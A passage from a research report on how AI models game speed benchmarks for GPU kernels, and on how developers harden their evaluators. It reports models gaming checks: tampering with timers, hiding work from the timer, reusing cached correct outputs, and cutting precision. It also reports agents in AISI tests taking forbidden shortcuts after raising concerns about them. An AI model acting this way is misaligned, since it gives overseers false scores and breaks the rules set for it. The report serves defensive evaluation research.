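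Both the new kernel and the baseline could use the GPU's cache, which is faster than its main memory, if the matrix were small enough to fit. Starting any kernel takes a few microseconds. If the new kernel took 5 microseconds in total, a speed-up of 859.8 would mean the baseline took 4.3 milliseconds, which is far too long for such a small matrix.

Very large speed-ups can be real when the baseline does unnecessary work. Li, Wang and colleagues report a speed-up of 64 on Task 12, the diagonal-matrix multiplication from the first section. Tasks 4 and 5 have no such shortcut, because every entry can affect the result. The highest speed-up that Li, Wang and colleagues report on any of KernelBench's 250 tasks is 120.

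Barnes's two figures therefore almost certainly don't measure real gains over a properly working baseline, but they are not evidence that the model cheated. The baseline may have run abnormally slowly, the timer may have missed some of the new kernel's work, or the kernel may have skipped work without failing the correctness test.

Barnes's other results narrow down the possible causes a little. The best speed-ups averaged 220.9 for the random seed with published results for each task and 226.9 over two seeds, so the other seed averaged about 233. A single timing glitch is unlikely to explain both seeds' averages. The baseline is also unlikely to have always been hundreds of times too slow, because almost any correct kernel would then have beaten it, and at the start of the training run in the second section, only 4 of the 64 kernels for these tasks were both correct and faster than the baseline.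 The problem probably affected only some measurements or some kernels.

Task 5 doesn't fit Barnes's explanation that some tasks have more room for improvement, because its memory limit leaves little. The same running times also determine fast_1, so if they are wrong, some successes in the comparison of surprising and confident kernels may be false passes.

### What models did to running times

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required. This can actually make a kernel faster, so a better timer would not catch it. Other submissions interfered with the timing functions (3.3%), did work where the timer didn't record it (2.5%), or saved correct outputs during the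 correctness check and reused them during timing (1.6%).

Thresholds don't prevent this kind of cheating. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that on GSO, whose main score is pass or fail, up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests missed.

Developers have added several defences to the basic correctness gate. Baronio and colleagues give no reward to a response that uses any PyTorch functional operator. *MusaCoder* also penalizes forbidden calls to PyTorch, and its evaluator reports cheating separately from ordinary errors.

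More varied tests make it harder for an incorrect kernel to pass. Li, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 random inputs because they found 5 insufficient, although Ouyang and colleagues had seen no difference between 5 and 100 in their smaller sample. The Stanford lab added an option to draw inputs from several probability distributions and repaired tasks whose correct output barely depended on the input. In one such task, a softmax applied after a global average always gave 1, so a program could ignore its input and still be right.

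Hardware limits can expose impossible running times. In the Stanford lab's example, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. KernelBench's code also warns developers about speed-ups above a set threshold. A threshold of 10 would flag the genuine speed-up of 64 on Task 12, so developers should inspect flagged results rather than reject them automatically.

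Developers can also limit the reward for a false score. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses the natural logarithm of the speed-up to guide a search. A speed-up of 2 earns 0.69 and one of 104.89 earns 4.65, which is about 7 times as much, although the speed-up is 52 times as large. With the cap that Liu and colleagues use at AMD, a false speed-up of 104.89 earns no more than a genuine one of 4. They report that typical speed-ups in training stayed well below the cap, so it rarely reduced the reward for a genuine kernel.

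An exploit still earns the maximum reward under a cap, though. The cap can also hide the exploit if developers record only the capped reward, so they can train on that reward but record the raw speed-up as well.

### Hardening the evaluator

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for weaknesses in evaluators. They first moved the evaluator into a separate environment that the agent could not modify. For KernelBench, they also timed the kernels from an outside process. One AI agent then looked for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and another repaired the evaluator. The software accepted a repair only if known honest solutions still passed and a new agent could still solve the task.

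Three stronger models then attacked the evaluators, with three attempts per task. On KernelBench, an attack succeeded if the evaluator reported at least a tenfold speed-up and a judge model confirmed that the agent had cheated. Zeng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Terminal Bench and SETA, two collections of command-line tasks, where an attack had to earn full marks.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the attackers had no hints and could not see the evaluator's code. The first number in each cell is for the original evaluator, and the second is for the evaluator after it was separated from the agent.

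| Attacker | KernelBench, 53 tasks | Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | SETA, 155 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% / 0.0% | 43.5% / 19.9% | 69.0% / 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% / 3.1% | 69.9% / 30.1% | 90.1% / 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% / 1.3% | 23.2% / 19.9% | 71.2% / 63.2% |

KernelBench's speed score was at first easier to attack than Terminal Bench's tests, but after separation it was by far the hardest of the three. The tasks and the definitions of success differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density. But KernelBench's score was just as finely graded after separation as before, and attacks on it went from usually succeeding to almost always failing.

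Attackers that could read the evaluator's code did much better. On KernelBench, between 74.2% and 96.9% of their attempts still succeeded after separation. The rounds of attack and repair lowered these rates by 11.3 to 34.0 percentage points, to between 44.0% and 81.1%. Even then, each model could cheat on at least three quarters of the tasks in one of its three attempts. In one example, the attacker responded to earlier repairs by returning correct results during the first checks, then wrong results that took less computation.

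Stricter evaluators can also reject honest work. On Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5 solved the task honestly in 91% of attempts after the full procedure, but in only 71% when the software accepted repairs without checking them. Hardening KernelBench cost about $4.42 per task in model fees, which is little compared with the cost of training on a faulty evaluator.

### Evaluators that can prove failure but not success

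Even a well-isolated evaluator may be reliable in only one direction, which *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls one-sided verification. For example, a program that fails a valid unit test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still have faults that the tests don't cover.

Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct and all of these pass every test, but 5% of the wrong programs also pass. A program that passes then has a 69% chance of being correct. If the model learns during training to exploit the tests, so that half of its wrong programs pass, that chance drops to 18%. In both cases, a program that fails is certainly wrong.

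Standard GRPO treats passes and failures as equally trustworthy. Negative-only training makes failed outputs less likely but doesn't directly reward passing ones, so it doesn't directly reinforce successful exploits. This protection is only partial, because making failures less likely makes other outputs more likely, including exploits. Negative-only training also discards the information in genuine successes.

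Running times can also help detect cheating. A measured time shorter than the hardware allows proves that something is wrong, though a longer one doesn't rule out cheating. An evaluator that records only pass or fail doesn't keep the running time needed for this check.

### How often agents cheat

Current models cheat even when nobody asks them to. In its tests of hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the permitted scope. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models took forbidden shortcuts, and their answers to later questions described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions, then carrying them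 out.

Those tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent usually succeeds by finding a hidden piece of text, so a binary goal was enough to prompt cheating. AISI used a language model to review the agents' reasoning and actions, and it treats its results as lower bounds because the reviewer can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used its own tool to find successful cheating in past evaluations and had people confirm each case, but it also warns that the tool may have missed some.

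The available cheating rates don't show that graded scores lead to more cheating, because the models, tasks and detection methods all differ. The rates include 14.5% of submissions on SOL-ExecBench, up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO, and 28.6% on SWE-bench before the Qwen team's changes. For a proper comparison, researchers would train the same model twice on the same tasks with the same imperfect evaluator, rewarding the raw speed-up in one run and only whether the speed-up passes a threshold in the other. They would then count exploits with a separate, stricter evaluator.

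Cheating learned in training may also spread to other behaviour. *School of Reward Hacks*, which Zeng and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning a model on examples of reward hacking can cause other kinds of misaligned behaviour. They also cite an August 2026 statement by Anthropic as evidence that exploitable training environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment. As they describe them, neither finding depends on whether the exploited reward was graded or binary.
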